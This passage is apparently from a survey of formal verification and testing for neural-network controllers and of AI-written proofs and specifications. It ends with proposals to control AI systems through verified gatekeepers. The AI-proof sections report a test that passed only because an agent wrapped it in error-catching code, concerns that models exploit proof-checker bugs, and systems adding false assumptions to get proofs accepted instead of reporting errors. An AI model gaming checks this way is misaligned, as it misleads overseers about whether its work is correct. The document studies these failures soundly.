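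*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) applied VerifAI to TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system. A neural network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's position on the runway, and an ordinary controller steers. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 m of the centre line. The tests started it up to 8 m away, so the researchers gave it ten seconds to get within 1.5 m and then required it to stay there for the rest of the 30-second run.

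Over 4,000 randomly chosen runs were enough to find many failures. TaxiNet met the requirement in only 55.2% of them and left the runway in 9.1%. The researchers then looked for the causes:

- It consistently failed in the dim light of early morning.
- About 1,450 m along the runway, where another runway crosses and hides the markings, it veered off completely.
- On clear afternoons its performance was erratic. The researchers suspected the aircraft's own shadow, which moves across the picture during the afternoon. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the erratic behaviour stopped.

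The failed runs were also repeated with the aircraft's true position in place of the network's estimate. All of them then met the requirement, so the network had caused all the failures.

Retraining on images from the same family of scenes raised the success rate to 82%. In another version, the researchers used a Halton sequence to spread the training scenes more evenly. The simplest Halton sequence places points between 0 and 1 at ½, ¼, ¾, ⅛ and so on, so that each new point fills a gap, whereas random points tend to cluster. The resulting network succeeded in 83% of runs and left the runway in only 0.6%, but it still failed at the crossing. Its failure rate of about one run in six is far too high for carrying passengers. The study is useful mainly for its diagnosis, because engineers can tell what to fix once they know that the shadow causes errors, but not from a list of altered pixels.

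### Searching for likely near collisions

A search that controls other vehicles can nearly always cause a crash, for example by making an oncoming car swerve at the last moment. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) therefore looks for the most likely failures. The paper tests prototypes of ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu. The prototypes were ordinary software, but the method treats the system as a black box, so it also works on neural networks.

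The search chooses the random numbers that drive the simulation, which determine how the pilots fly when they have no instructions to follow. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method that tries many sequences of choices and spends more time on the promising ones. Each run scores

the sum of log p over all steps, plus a large bonus for a near collision, or minus the closest distance if there was none.

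Here p is the probability density of each step under a statistical model of real air traffic, so the best score goes to a near collision that requires only ordinary flying. A near collision means two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

The search found near collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 among three. Ordinary random simulation found none in the same computing time. The encounters began in positions likely to end badly, and the search then steered the pilots towards near collisions, so these shares are not accident rates. The development team could learn more from how the failures happened. In one, two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot took to respond to an instruction to climb, so the other aircraft was above by the time the pilot obeyed.

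A more serious pattern involved three aircraft. Aircraft exchange messages in pairs to settle which one climbs and which one descends, and in rare cases all three receive contradictory messages. The system then gives all three the same instruction, so they approach each other without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of this problem, which also affected TCAS, the older system that ACAS X was to replace.

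Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side and searched for encounters that only one of them handled safely. From 2,700 starting positions, they found 28 near collisions that occurred only with ACAS X and 39 only with TCAS. This is consistent with simulations of 75 million encounters, in which ACAS X reduced the probability of a near collision by 17%. The search also gave the developers specific cases where ACAS X did worse, often because it warns later to avoid unnecessary alerts.

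### Computing every state the loop can reach

Falsification can't prove that a vehicle is safe. Closed-loop reachability attempts this by calculating with sets of states instead of single runs. Suppose a car is between 50 and 52 m from an obstacle and travelling at 10 to 11 m/s. A network controls the brakes, and a verifier has proved that it reduces the speed by 2 to 3 m/s every second until the car stops. As a cautious simplification, assume the car covers each second at the speed it had at the start of that second:

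| Time | Distance | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 50–52 m | 10–11 m/s |
| 1 s | 39–42 m | 7–9 m/s |
| 2 s | 30–35 m | 4–7 m/s |
| 3 s | 23–31 m | 1–5 m/s |
| 4 s | 18–30 m | 0–3 m/s |
| 5 s | 15–30 m | 0–1 m/s |
| 6 s | 14–30 m | 0 m/s |

Every possible run stops at least 14 m from the obstacle. The proof covers all the starting states and anything the network does within its proved limits.

The range of distances grew from 2 m to 16 m, partly because the calculation includes impossible states. After one second, for instance, it allows a car 39 m away at 7 m/s, although a car that close must have started at 11 m/s and can't be slower than 8 m/s. Over many steps, such errors can build up until the set includes a collision that could never happen. Reachability tools therefore use shapes that record how distance and speed depend on each other, and they recalculate the network's limits for the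 states at each step. They also have to cover the moments between steps.

An annual contest called ARCH-COMP compares such tools on networks that control physical systems. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024) found that results had improved on the previous year, with some tools up to ten times faster on certain problems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest contest, in which four tools worked on 12 problems. That is far fewer than the 13 tools in the 2026 contest for networks on their own.

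Researchers have also used reachability analysis to help determine whether a collision avoidance network's advice keeps two aircraft apart. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) cites such proofs for HCAS and VCAS, simplified open-source systems based on early ACAS X prototypes. It also cites a later comparison, which concluded that no existing tool can both settle every question and handle large problems.

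### Proving what happens between two tests

A driving test in clear weather and another in thick fog don't show what happens in light fog. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, tried to cover the gap with a proof. They trained small networks to steer a simulated car from camera images, on a highway and on a city road with tighter bends. At each of many positions along the route, they recorded one image in clear weather and one in fog, at night or in low sun. They then blended the two:

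image(s) = clear image + s × (fog image − clear image), with s from 0 to 1.

All the fog strengths at one position now depend on a single number, s. The researchers divided the range of s into 16 pieces. For each piece, they used CROWN, the method behind α,β-CROWN, to bound how far the steering could move from its clear-weather value.

They derived the permitted steering error from the width of the lane. The lane is 3.5 m wide and the car 2.164 m, which leaves 0.668 m on each side. At speed v, a steering error e (in radians) that lasts T seconds moves a car with wheelbase L sideways by about

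v²T²e / 2L.

With v = 8.94 m/s, L = 3.005 m and T = 1.85 s, an error of 0.84° uses up the entire 0.668 m margin. The proof succeeds if the average error along the route can't exceed 0.84°.

For each road, the researchers trained one network on clear weather only and another on all the conditions. This gave 12 comparisons between a proof attempt and laps in the simulator. The two agreed in all six highway cases and in four of the six on the city road. In the other two, the car stayed in its lane in the simulator but the proof failed, because the proof also allows the fog or darkness to change from one position to the next, while the simulator applies the same strength to the whole road. Real fog comes in patches, so the stricter test is sensible.

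The proof calculations also showed that some intermediate strengths may be dangerous. For the network trained only on clear weather, low sun on the city road produced an average error of 0.37 times the limit at full strength, but 1.87 times the limit at 60% strength. Checking only the recorded images would have missed this larger error. Ghalan and colleagues use it to explain why the car left its lane on every lap. But those laps took place at full strength, where the average error was within the limit, and nobody has yet driven the car at intermediate strengths.

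The average may be the problem, because an error of ten times the limit at 5% of positions and none elsewhere averages only half the limit, although the car would leave the road at those positions. The proof also doesn't account for errors that the network already makes in clear weather. In one certified case, the car used all of the available 0.668 m. The researchers chose T = 1.85 s by looking at when cars left the lane on the highway, so the agreement there is partly a result of that choice. The method is a promising way to find conditions worth testing, but it doesn't yet prove that the car stays in its lane.

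*RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) combines proof and search in the opposite order. It analyses ordinary control programs and uses a neural network as the model of the plant. A program with k paths that runs H times has kᴴ possible sequences of paths, so 3 paths and 20 runs give about 3.5 billion. RampoNN groups the sequences and uses reachability to bound the robustness score of each group. If the bounds are 0.4 and 3, every execution in the group is safe and the tool discards the group. If they are −1 and 2, the group may contain a violation, and a falsification tool searches it.

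On a water tank and a car engine controller, the method sped up the search for violations by up to 98.27%. It assumes a limit on the error in the network's model of the plant. If that limit is too low, the method may discard a group that contains a real failure.

### A simple controller that can take over

Engineers can also guard against a network's mistakes while the vehicle is running. In the Simplex architecture, the network normally controls the vehicle, but if the vehicle gets too close to an unsafe state, a monitor switches control to a simpler controller that engineers have proved safe. For the speed limiter, the monitor could be a single line that replaces any result above 120 with 120, so that the property holds whatever the rest of the program does.

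The monitor in a moving vehicle must switch to the simple controller while that controller can still prevent an accident. A car travelling at 20 m/s that slows by 5 m/s every second needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m to stop. If the monitor checks every tenth of a second, the car may travel another 2 m before the next check. For the car to stop 2 m from an obstacle, the monitor must switch when the obstacle is at least 44 m away, or farther if the network might accelerate before the switch. Switching earlier is safer but makes the network less useful.

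The proof covers the monitor, the simple controller and the equations for the car's movement, so nobody has to analyse the network that is driving. But the monitor needs an accurate distance measurement. If it had relied on the network that missed the cones in front of the orange car, it would have missed them too. The monitor therefore needs either a separate sensor, such as radar, or a proved limit on that network's error.

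Some vehicles, such as aircraft, also have no simple safe action, because they can't stop in mid-air the way a car can usually brake. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a workshop report, describes a drone for inspecting underground mines, where satellite navigation doesn't work. If the drone loses its signal, it has to retrace its path and land without hitting the walls or a person. This fallback is itself difficult autonomous flying, and the project analysed its safety separately.

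### Checking every input with a Safety Net

For a few learned components, engineers can test every input and correct every mistake. Christensen and colleagues did this for HCAS, which advises pilots to turn, and VCAS, which advises them to climb or descend. Both systems originally looked up their advice in tables. The researchers trained networks to reproduce the tables and ran them on every entry. Wherever a network gave the wrong advice, they stored the right advice in a table of exceptions. The networks and the table of exceptions form a Safety Net. In use, the system checks the exceptions first and runs the network only if the input isn't listed there.

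| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Inputs checked | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Network correct | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Size of exceptions | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |

The combined system agrees with the original table on every entry. A badly trained network would therefore be just as safe, though it would need a larger table of exceptions. The researchers had no reason to hold back test data, because the network is never used on an entry outside its training data.

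The guarantee applies only to the values in the table. HCAS has 41 values for each of two angles, or one every 9° if evenly spaced. The system rounds a real encounter to the nearest entry, and the sweep doesn't show whether that entry's advice is right for the real encounter. An earlier Safety Net study proved agreement over continuous ranges of inputs, but for a smaller part of the problem. Neither guarantee shows that the table's own advice is safe.

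The Safety Nets also take more memory than simple tables of advice for the same systems would. Storing one byte of advice for each entry would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would bring VCAS down to 20 MiB. They compare their systems with a table of at least 4 GiB for ACAS X, but HCAS and VCAS are much simpler. Any real saving would have to come from larger systems, which they haven't yet tried.

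Testing every combination of inputs is feasible only if the component has few inputs, each input takes a limited number of values, and the right answer for every combination is already known. At the measured speed of 46 microseconds per answer, one processor could check all of VCAS in under half an hour. The full ACAS Xu has about 1.2 billion combinations for each part of the system, which would take less than a day per part. But each additional input with 40 values multiplies the time by 40. Camera images have far too many combinations to test this way, and there is no table of right answers for them.

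### What aviation regulators ask for

MC/DC, like other code coverage, is of little use for a network. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance on what developers should show instead, and Christensen and colleagues summarise its 2024 version. Developers first define the operational design domain, which is the full range of conditions in which the component may work. They then have to:

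- give a numerical limit on how much worse the network may perform on new data than on its training data
- verify the trained network against its requirements, and verify it again in the form that will run on the aircraft
- show that its behaviour is stable throughout the operational design domain, including at the edges and in unusual combinations of conditions.

The first of these is hard to meet because, as EASA acknowledges, the bounds from statistical theory are usually too loose to be useful for large networks. A Safety Net avoids the problem by checking every entry, so the gap between training and use is zero, but only if the regulator accepts the grid of entries as the whole domain.

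EASA has proposed a new version of the rules that covers artificial intelligence in general, and it was still under consultation when Christensen and colleagues wrote in 2026. A joint group of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE was also preparing AS6983, a standard for machine learning in aviation. Christensen and colleagues cite work showing that some learned components, such as one that recognises runway signs, can meet existing rules up to level C, the middle of five levels. The usual methods are not enough for more critical functions.

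Car makers face a similar difficulty. Ghalan and colleagues explain that the main safety standard for car electronics, ISO 26262, calls for engineers to list the ways each component can fail, which nobody can do for a large neural network. ISO 21448 also covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as when a working camera misreads a shadow. The newer standards ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 directly address AI components and autonomous products, respectively.

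### When the simulator is wrong

Nearly all of this evidence depends on a model of the world. The simulator used for TaxiNet seemed to draw no rain below a setting of about 25%, so the tests left out light rain. In the ACAS X tests, the sensors had no noise and the pilots always obeyed after a fixed delay. Dreossi and colleagues note in their VerifAI paper that engineers often turn to AI because the surroundings are too complicated to describe. A proof or simulation of such a system still needs a description of those surroundings.

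Tests on real hardware can reveal such errors. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a robotic arm meant to catch space debris. Engineers had written 20 formal requirements for the arm, and some that appeared satisfied in simulation ran into the limits of the physical equipment.

However, real tests can't replace simulation. Ghalan and colleagues cite a calculation that, on roads with one fatal accident per 662 million km, it would take about 6.6 billion km of driving to show that an automated car does better. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) describes two major flight tests during the development of ACAS Xa, the version for passenger aircraft, and a later nine-month evaluation across the United States. Cost and safety limited the development flights to a small number of encounters in which the aircraft stayed a safe distance apart. The crews therefore couldn't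 re-create the near collisions that Lee and colleagues had found, but such flights can show engineers where the system or their test methods need correcting.

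## Language models that write tests and proofs, from 2022

Someone has to state what a program should do before a solver or fuzzer can check it for failures other than crashes. Programmers leave hints about the intended behavior in function names, comments and documentation. Language models can turn these hints, which solvers can't use, into tests and specifications.

In 2022 Bei Chen and colleagues at Microsoft showed that tests written by a language model can be useful even if some of them are wrong. Their system, CodeT, had a model write many versions of a program from an English description and, separately, a set of tests. It then chose a version that passed many of the tests and behaved like many of the other versions. On a standard set of programming exercises, this raised the share solved with a single answer from 47% to 65.8%. In the same year, Yuhuai Wu and colleagues had a language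 model translate problems from mathematics competitions into the formal language of Isabelle, a proof checker. About a quarter of the translations were perfect.

### Properties inferred from names and comments

With QuickCheck, a programmer writes the property and the tool generates the inputs. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, describes an AI agent that writes the properties itself after reading a piece of code and its documentation. The agent then tests them with Hypothesis, a Python tool similar to QuickCheck.

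The agent considers whether a failed test means the code or the property is wrong, and whether a passing test was worth running. One test passed only because the agent had wrapped it in code that caught every error. When the agent noticed this and removed the wrapper, the test exposed a bug.

Another bug was in the *wald* function of NumPy, a widely used library for numerical work. The function draws random numbers from the Wald distribution, which contains only positive numbers. The agent tested for this property and found that the function sometimes returned negative numbers. The agent's proposed repair was wrong, but the researchers traced the fault to a loss of precision and wrote a formula whose relative error was nearly ten orders of magnitude smaller.

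The agent produced 984 bug reports on more than 100 Python packages. The researchers checked 50 of them by hand and found that 56% described real bugs and 32% described bugs worth reporting to the developers. They then had a language model score all the reports against a checklist based on this review. Among the top-scoring reports, 86% were valid and 81% were worth reporting, so developers with little time can start with those. These figures don't show how many bugs the agent missed.

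The researchers sent five reports to developers, who had accepted repairs for three of the bugs when the article appeared. The developers of dateutil, a date-handling library, rejected one report. The agent had found that the function *easter* returns a date that isn't a Sunday for some years in the Julian calendar. The developers replied that this was intended and followed from the difference between calendar systems. An agent could make a similar mistake with the speed limiter, because the code alone doesn't show whether the result may exceed 120. The agent might infer from the name "limit" and the number 120 that it never should, or it might take mode 998 for a deliberate exception that mechanics use.

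Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using language models to find bugs that don't cause crashes. The simplest methods worked best, so an elaborate agent may not be necessary.

### Proofs from an unreliable author

Someone has to notice when a language model writes a wrong test, but a proof checker such as Lean rejects a wrong proof, and the model tries again. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing proofs is therefore one of the best uses of language models, since any nonsense they produce along the way doesn't matter. The checker is a small program, so people can examine it far more thoroughly than they could examine the proofs.

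That argument holds only if the checker rejects false proofs even when their author is trying to fool it. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, notes that when people discuss new Lean proofs, they now consider that a language model may have exploited a bug in the checker's core. Many also validate the proofs with Comparator, a tool that checks that the finished proof proves the original statement and uses only permitted axioms.

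### From a fuzzing harness to a theorem

A fuzzing harness is already close to a specification. One for the limiter might be:

```
harness(data):
    if length(data) != 8: return
    speed = first 4 bytes of data
    mode  = last 4 bytes of data
    assert limit(speed, mode) <= 120
```

A fuzzer searches for a byte string that makes the assertion fail, and the corresponding theorem is that none exists.

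In October 2026 Anthropic and the formal-methods company Theorem applied this idea to open-source libraries in OSS-Fuzz. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 harnesses for 123 libraries. The method works roughly as follows:

1. **Compile.** A compiler turns the harness and the library into one program for RISC-V, an open processor design with a fairly simple set of instructions.
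2. **Model the machine.** A mathematical model defines how each instruction changes the processor's registers and memory, and how the Linux operating system responds to the program's requests.
3. **State the theorem.** For every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.
4. **Write the proof.** Claude writes it for Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean. Such a proof usually handles loops by Floyd's method, with a fact that holds in every round.
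5. **Check it.** Rocq accepts the proof or reports where it fails. If the theorem is false, every attempt fails, and the case that can't be proved often points to the bug. Someone can then repair the library and prove the theorem for the new version.

The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could not cover them all. For the limiter, the proof attempt would fail on the branch where the cap is MAX, because Claude would have to show that a speed of 121 gives a result of at most 120, which is false.

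The proofs are very long, totalling 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). OpenNET's Russian-language news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) adds that a program with 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or roughly 33 per instruction. People could not realistically have written proofs on this scale by hand. The seL4 proof took about twenty person-years, although it also establishes much more than the absence of crashes.

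According to OpenNET, Claude also found and repaired hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) states that some of the bugs had gone undetected for years. Fuzzers had already been running on these libraries, so the bugs are good evidence that attempting a proof can catch errors that testing misses.

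A proof doesn't cover functions that its harness never calls. If the harness contains no assertion about the result, the proof rules out only crashes and memory errors.

They also apply only to single-threaded programs on the modelled processor and operating system. Most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and link them to other code when the program starts, whereas the proved programs already contain all their code. Recompiling a library for an ordinary laptop produces different machine code, which needs its own proof.

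### x86 programs and Signal

Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, the security company Zellic published a first step towards such proofs for x86, the processor family in most laptops and servers. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, explains why x86 is harder than RISC-V. Before a C program on Linux runs its own code, a standard library prepares memory and other resources. The usual version of that library, glibc, executes about ten times as many distinct instructions at this stage on x86 as the simpler library in the RISC-V work. The glibc function for comparing text has 316 instructions and 45 jumps in the version Zellic had to analyse, compared with 14 instructions and 4 jumps on RISC-V.

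Six weeks after starting the project, Zellic and its partner V12 proved a security property of one complete program, from when Linux starts it until it exits. The proof relies on one specific processor model and assumes that Linux never refuses a request for memory and that nothing outside the program interferes with it. The theorem also allows the program to crash during glibc's setup, provided it does nothing forbidden before then.

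Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, report that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code agents verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal down to individual machine instructions. They say the proof has more than three million lines of Lean, while EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) gives about 6.5 million.

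Cryptographers have long proved that protocols are secure on paper, but a coding mistake can still expose the messages. A proof about machine instructions rules out such mistakes in the code it covers, which here is a harness for setting up one-to-one conversations and exchanging messages. The proof doesn't cover the rest of Signal's library, and it gives no protection if someone steals an unlocked phone.

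### Property-based tests as Lean theorems

Anthropic's theorems mostly require that nothing crashes, but many programmers have already written stronger requirements as property-based tests. The software company Galois collected such tests to see whether they could become theorems. Its *FVSpec* describes how three AI agents translate the tests from Python into Lean and leave the proofs blank for another system to fill in.

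The translation from Python to Lean is difficult because a Python test is a series of steps, and the agents have to work out which general statement those steps check. They also have to define in Lean how the Python code behaves.

The researchers collected 11,039 tests, 7,413 of them distinct. According to *FVSpec* (2026), the agents translated only 2,623 of the distinct tests (35%) into 9,415 theorems. The median theorem scored 0.65 on a measure of how faithfully it kept the original test's structure. An AI model classified 62% of the theorems as hard to prove, and the three language models that Galois tried, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.4, failed to prove many of them. Some of the theorems may also be false. Disproving one could reveal a bug that the programmer's own tests missed, but only if the translation is right.

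### A valid proof of the wrong statement

A translation can be valid Lean and still differ in meaning from the test. This is the main objection to the idea that AI will soon make software reliable by proving it correct. If proofs become easy to produce, the difficult part is deciding what to prove, which a proof checker can't help with.

It is easy to write a property that incorrect code satisfies. Maaz and colleagues introduce property-based testing with a test that checks whether each item in a sorting function's output is no larger than the next. A function that always returns an empty list passes, because an empty list contains nothing out of order. If the same property were stated as a theorem, an AI system could prove it for this function, even though the function doesn't sort.

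Language models also produce even emptier specifications. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) examines AI-written programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and separates three questions: whether the verifier accepted the proof, whether the proved statement is connected to the intended specification at all, and whether that specification captures the requirement. A simple text check can help with the second question by confirming that the program's stated guarantee mentions at least one definition from the specification, but it can't answer the third. If the definition is "P(x) is true for every x", the program passes both the verifier and the text check without guaranteeing anything.

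CLEVER, a set of 161 exercises for AI systems, provides the best measurement of the problem. Each exercise describes a function in English. The system has to write a formal specification and prove it equivalent to a reference specification written by a person. It then has to write the function and prove that it satisfies the reference.

In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) ran three AI systems on these exercises and examined the failures. They found that 80 of the 161 reference specifications were arguably wrong. CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted every finding. In 13 further exercises, the English description had more than one reasonable reading, so a system could lose credit for a good specification.

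The same study shows how much AI systems have improved at proof. When CLEVER appeared in 2025, the best systems completed one of its 161 exercises. In the audit, systems completed up to 59 under the original rules. On exercises with sound specifications, the best completed 96.2% when the researchers also accepted reasonable alternatives to the reference, so wrong references were a much bigger obstacle than finding proofs. These exercises are small, self-contained functions, and specifying a web browser would be far harder.

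### Models that differ from the code

In *The proof is in the spec*, Palina Tolmach and Natalie Klaus (2026) distinguish mistakes in a specification from mistakes in the mathematical model of the program. They work at Runtime Verification, which sells formal verification, so they benefit if people believe that specifications need experts, but their examples are convincing.

One research team asked Claude for a formal model of etcd, a program that keeps data consistent across several computers. Claude essentially returned the published description of Raft, the general method etcd uses. The model passed every check but bore little resemblance to etcd's actual code. A model of ZooKeeper, a similar program, kept votes in memory when it should have overwritten them. Such models from leading AI systems scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the real code.

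Another of their examples starts with a deliberate arithmetic error. If 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 9 × 5 = 45, but the researchers asked an AI system to formalise the claim that it is 51. The system wrote:

for every natural number x, if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51.

No natural number x satisfies 3ˣ = 5, since 3¹ is 3 and 3² is 9. A statement "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so Lean can prove any statement that assumes such an x exists. Rewarding a system for completing proofs gives it an incentive to weaken a statement by adding a false assumption instead of reporting an error.

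Proofs about machine code cover the same bytes that the processor runs, so they avoid the mistakes that come from modelling a program by hand and don't depend on the compiler. Keles agrees that this is an improvement but thinks it solves only a small part of the problem, since someone still has to model the processor and the operating system correctly.

Keles also argues that people can check a bug report much more easily than a proof. Anyone can run the program on the one input in a report, but a proof covers every input, so a mistake in any definition behind it may invalidate the whole result. CompCert and seL4 earned trust partly because other experts spent years examining their specifications. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by perhaps a thousand, but there aren't a thousand times as many experts to examine it. He therefore wants developers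 to list which properties they proved and what they assumed, instead of calling whole programs verified.

### Testing the specification

Engineers can also test a specification by giving it an input with a correct result, which it should accept, and the same input with a wrong result, which it should reject. For example, the sorting property accepts the wrong result [] for the input [3, 1, 2], so it is too weak.

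*VERINA* (2025), a set of exercises in Lean, uses test cases to check AI-written specifications. In one exercise, a function takes a number k that can be at most the number of distinct items in a list. An AI-written specification required k to be less than that number. A test with k equal to that number showed that the specification excluded a valid input.

Engineers can also catch an impossible condition, such as 3ˣ = 5, by having a solver look for a value that satisfies it. If none exists, the theorem doesn't apply to any values.

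Tolmach and Klaus recommend testing a model of a program by running both on the same generated inputs and comparing the results, much as Csmith compares compilers. Anthropic's project included a similar comparison. Claude wrote an interpreter for part of Python, with a proof that it follows a formal account of how Python behaves. The proof alone could not show whether that account was accurate. OpenNET reports that the interpreter's results matched those of the standard interpreter on 99.95% of 1.7 million random programs. The remaining 850 or so differences all came from known edge cases.

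Sosso and colleagues note that Feng and colleagues applied property-based testing to the same 161 CLEVER specifications and flagged 18 as defective, far fewer than the 80 in the audit. Most of the 18 accepted results that they should have rejected. Testing a specification requires knowing some right and wrong answers, so the oracle problem applies here too.

The audit found more problems by having AI systems write a second specification and try to prove that it was equivalent to the first, much as chip designers compare two versions of a circuit. A person can then examine each disagreement between the specifications. But two specifications can share a mistake, especially if the same AI system wrote both. Two self-contradictory specifications are also always equivalent, since no program satisfies either.

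People still have to read the specification, which is more practical than reading 600,000 lines of proof. This may take only a few minutes for a property such as "never crashes", but a specification of a program's full behaviour may be nearly as complicated as the program.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro propose using AI-written proofs to control AI systems themselves. An AI system more capable than any person could write programs that nobody understands, but it would have to prove that each one meets human requirements. A short, trusted verifier would check each proof, and the hardware would run only programs with verified proofs, so people would not have to trust the AI system or follow its reasoning.

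Trained neural networks are an obstacle to this plan because it is hard to prove anything about them. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest having AI tools work out what a network has learned and rewrite it as an ordinary program, which is easier to verify. The compact proofs about small transformers are a modest step in that direction, but much is still missing, since even those models contain unexplained noise.

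*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and sixteen co-authors, turned the idea into a broader framework. Among the co-authors are Christian Szegedy, Clark Barrett and Sanjit Seshia, whose work on adversarial examples, Reluplex and VerifAI appears in earlier sections. The framework has three parts:

- a **world model**, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings
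- a **safety specification**, which states which effects are acceptable
- a **verifier**, which produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The certificate may be probabilistic, showing for example that the chance of violating the specification is at most one in a million in every situation the world model allows. The framework also allows weaker forms of each part, down to testing with no formal guarantee. One way to apply it is to put a verified gatekeeper between an AI system and the equipment it controls, much like the monitor in the Simplex architecture.

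### Dickson's objections

Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argues that these proposals overstate what proof can achieve. A proof is about symbols, so engineers need a model of the physical world to conclude anything about it. Dickson argues that nobody has a good enough model for the most serious dangers.

Suppose an AI system designs a molecule, and the specification is that the molecule must not harm people. Proving this would require a model of how the molecule interacts with the human body, detailed enough to rule out every harmful effect. Biologists can't simulate a human body in anything like that detail. Even a perfect set of equations would need accurate measurements of the body's present state, which differs from person to person.

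Dickson doubts that better AI will remove this obstacle soon. Faster computers can speed up the reasoning needed to find a proof, but building a model of the body requires experiments and measurements. He also points out that a proof about software can come with the software for any user to check, whereas the buyer of a machine has to confirm that it matches its description, and someone may alter it afterwards.

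Supporters of guaranteed safe AI have two main replies. The first is that a model can be cautious instead of exact. Civil engineers assume a load heavier than any they expect and show that the bridge can carry it, so they don't have to predict the movement of every vehicle. The braking calculation in the previous section was cautious in the same way. This approach works when engineers can find limits that are both safe and useful. For the molecule, the only limit they could defend might be that it may do anything, and then no design would pass.

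The second reply is to choose a property that is easier to state. Engineers could prove that a DNA synthesis machine makes nothing without approval from an authorised laboratory, instead of proving that a DNA sequence is harmless. The proof is then about software, which is much easier to model. But the proof doesn't determine which sequences the laboratory should approve, and an attacker could build a machine without the restriction. Dickson's point about inspection also applies, since someone has to check that nobody has bypassed the software.

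The 2026 results support part of what Tegmark and Omohundro expected. AI systems now write proofs about real machine code at a scale that human experts could not match, and people can rely on the proofs without trusting the system that wrote them. People can now realistically prove properties of the software around an AI system, such as the code that limits which files and networks it can reach. Proven limits of this kind would be valuable even if nobody could prove anything about the AI system itself.

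None of these results covers neural networks or anything outside computers and cryptography. Processors are unusually well suited to proof because engineers design them to follow a written specification, but Spectre and Meltdown still exploited behaviour that the specification left out. A road, a patient or a financial market has no specification, so making proofs easier to produce does little to answer Dickson's main objection. Even if an AI system proved that the corrected limiter never returns more than 120, the vehicle could still exceed that speed on a steep hill.
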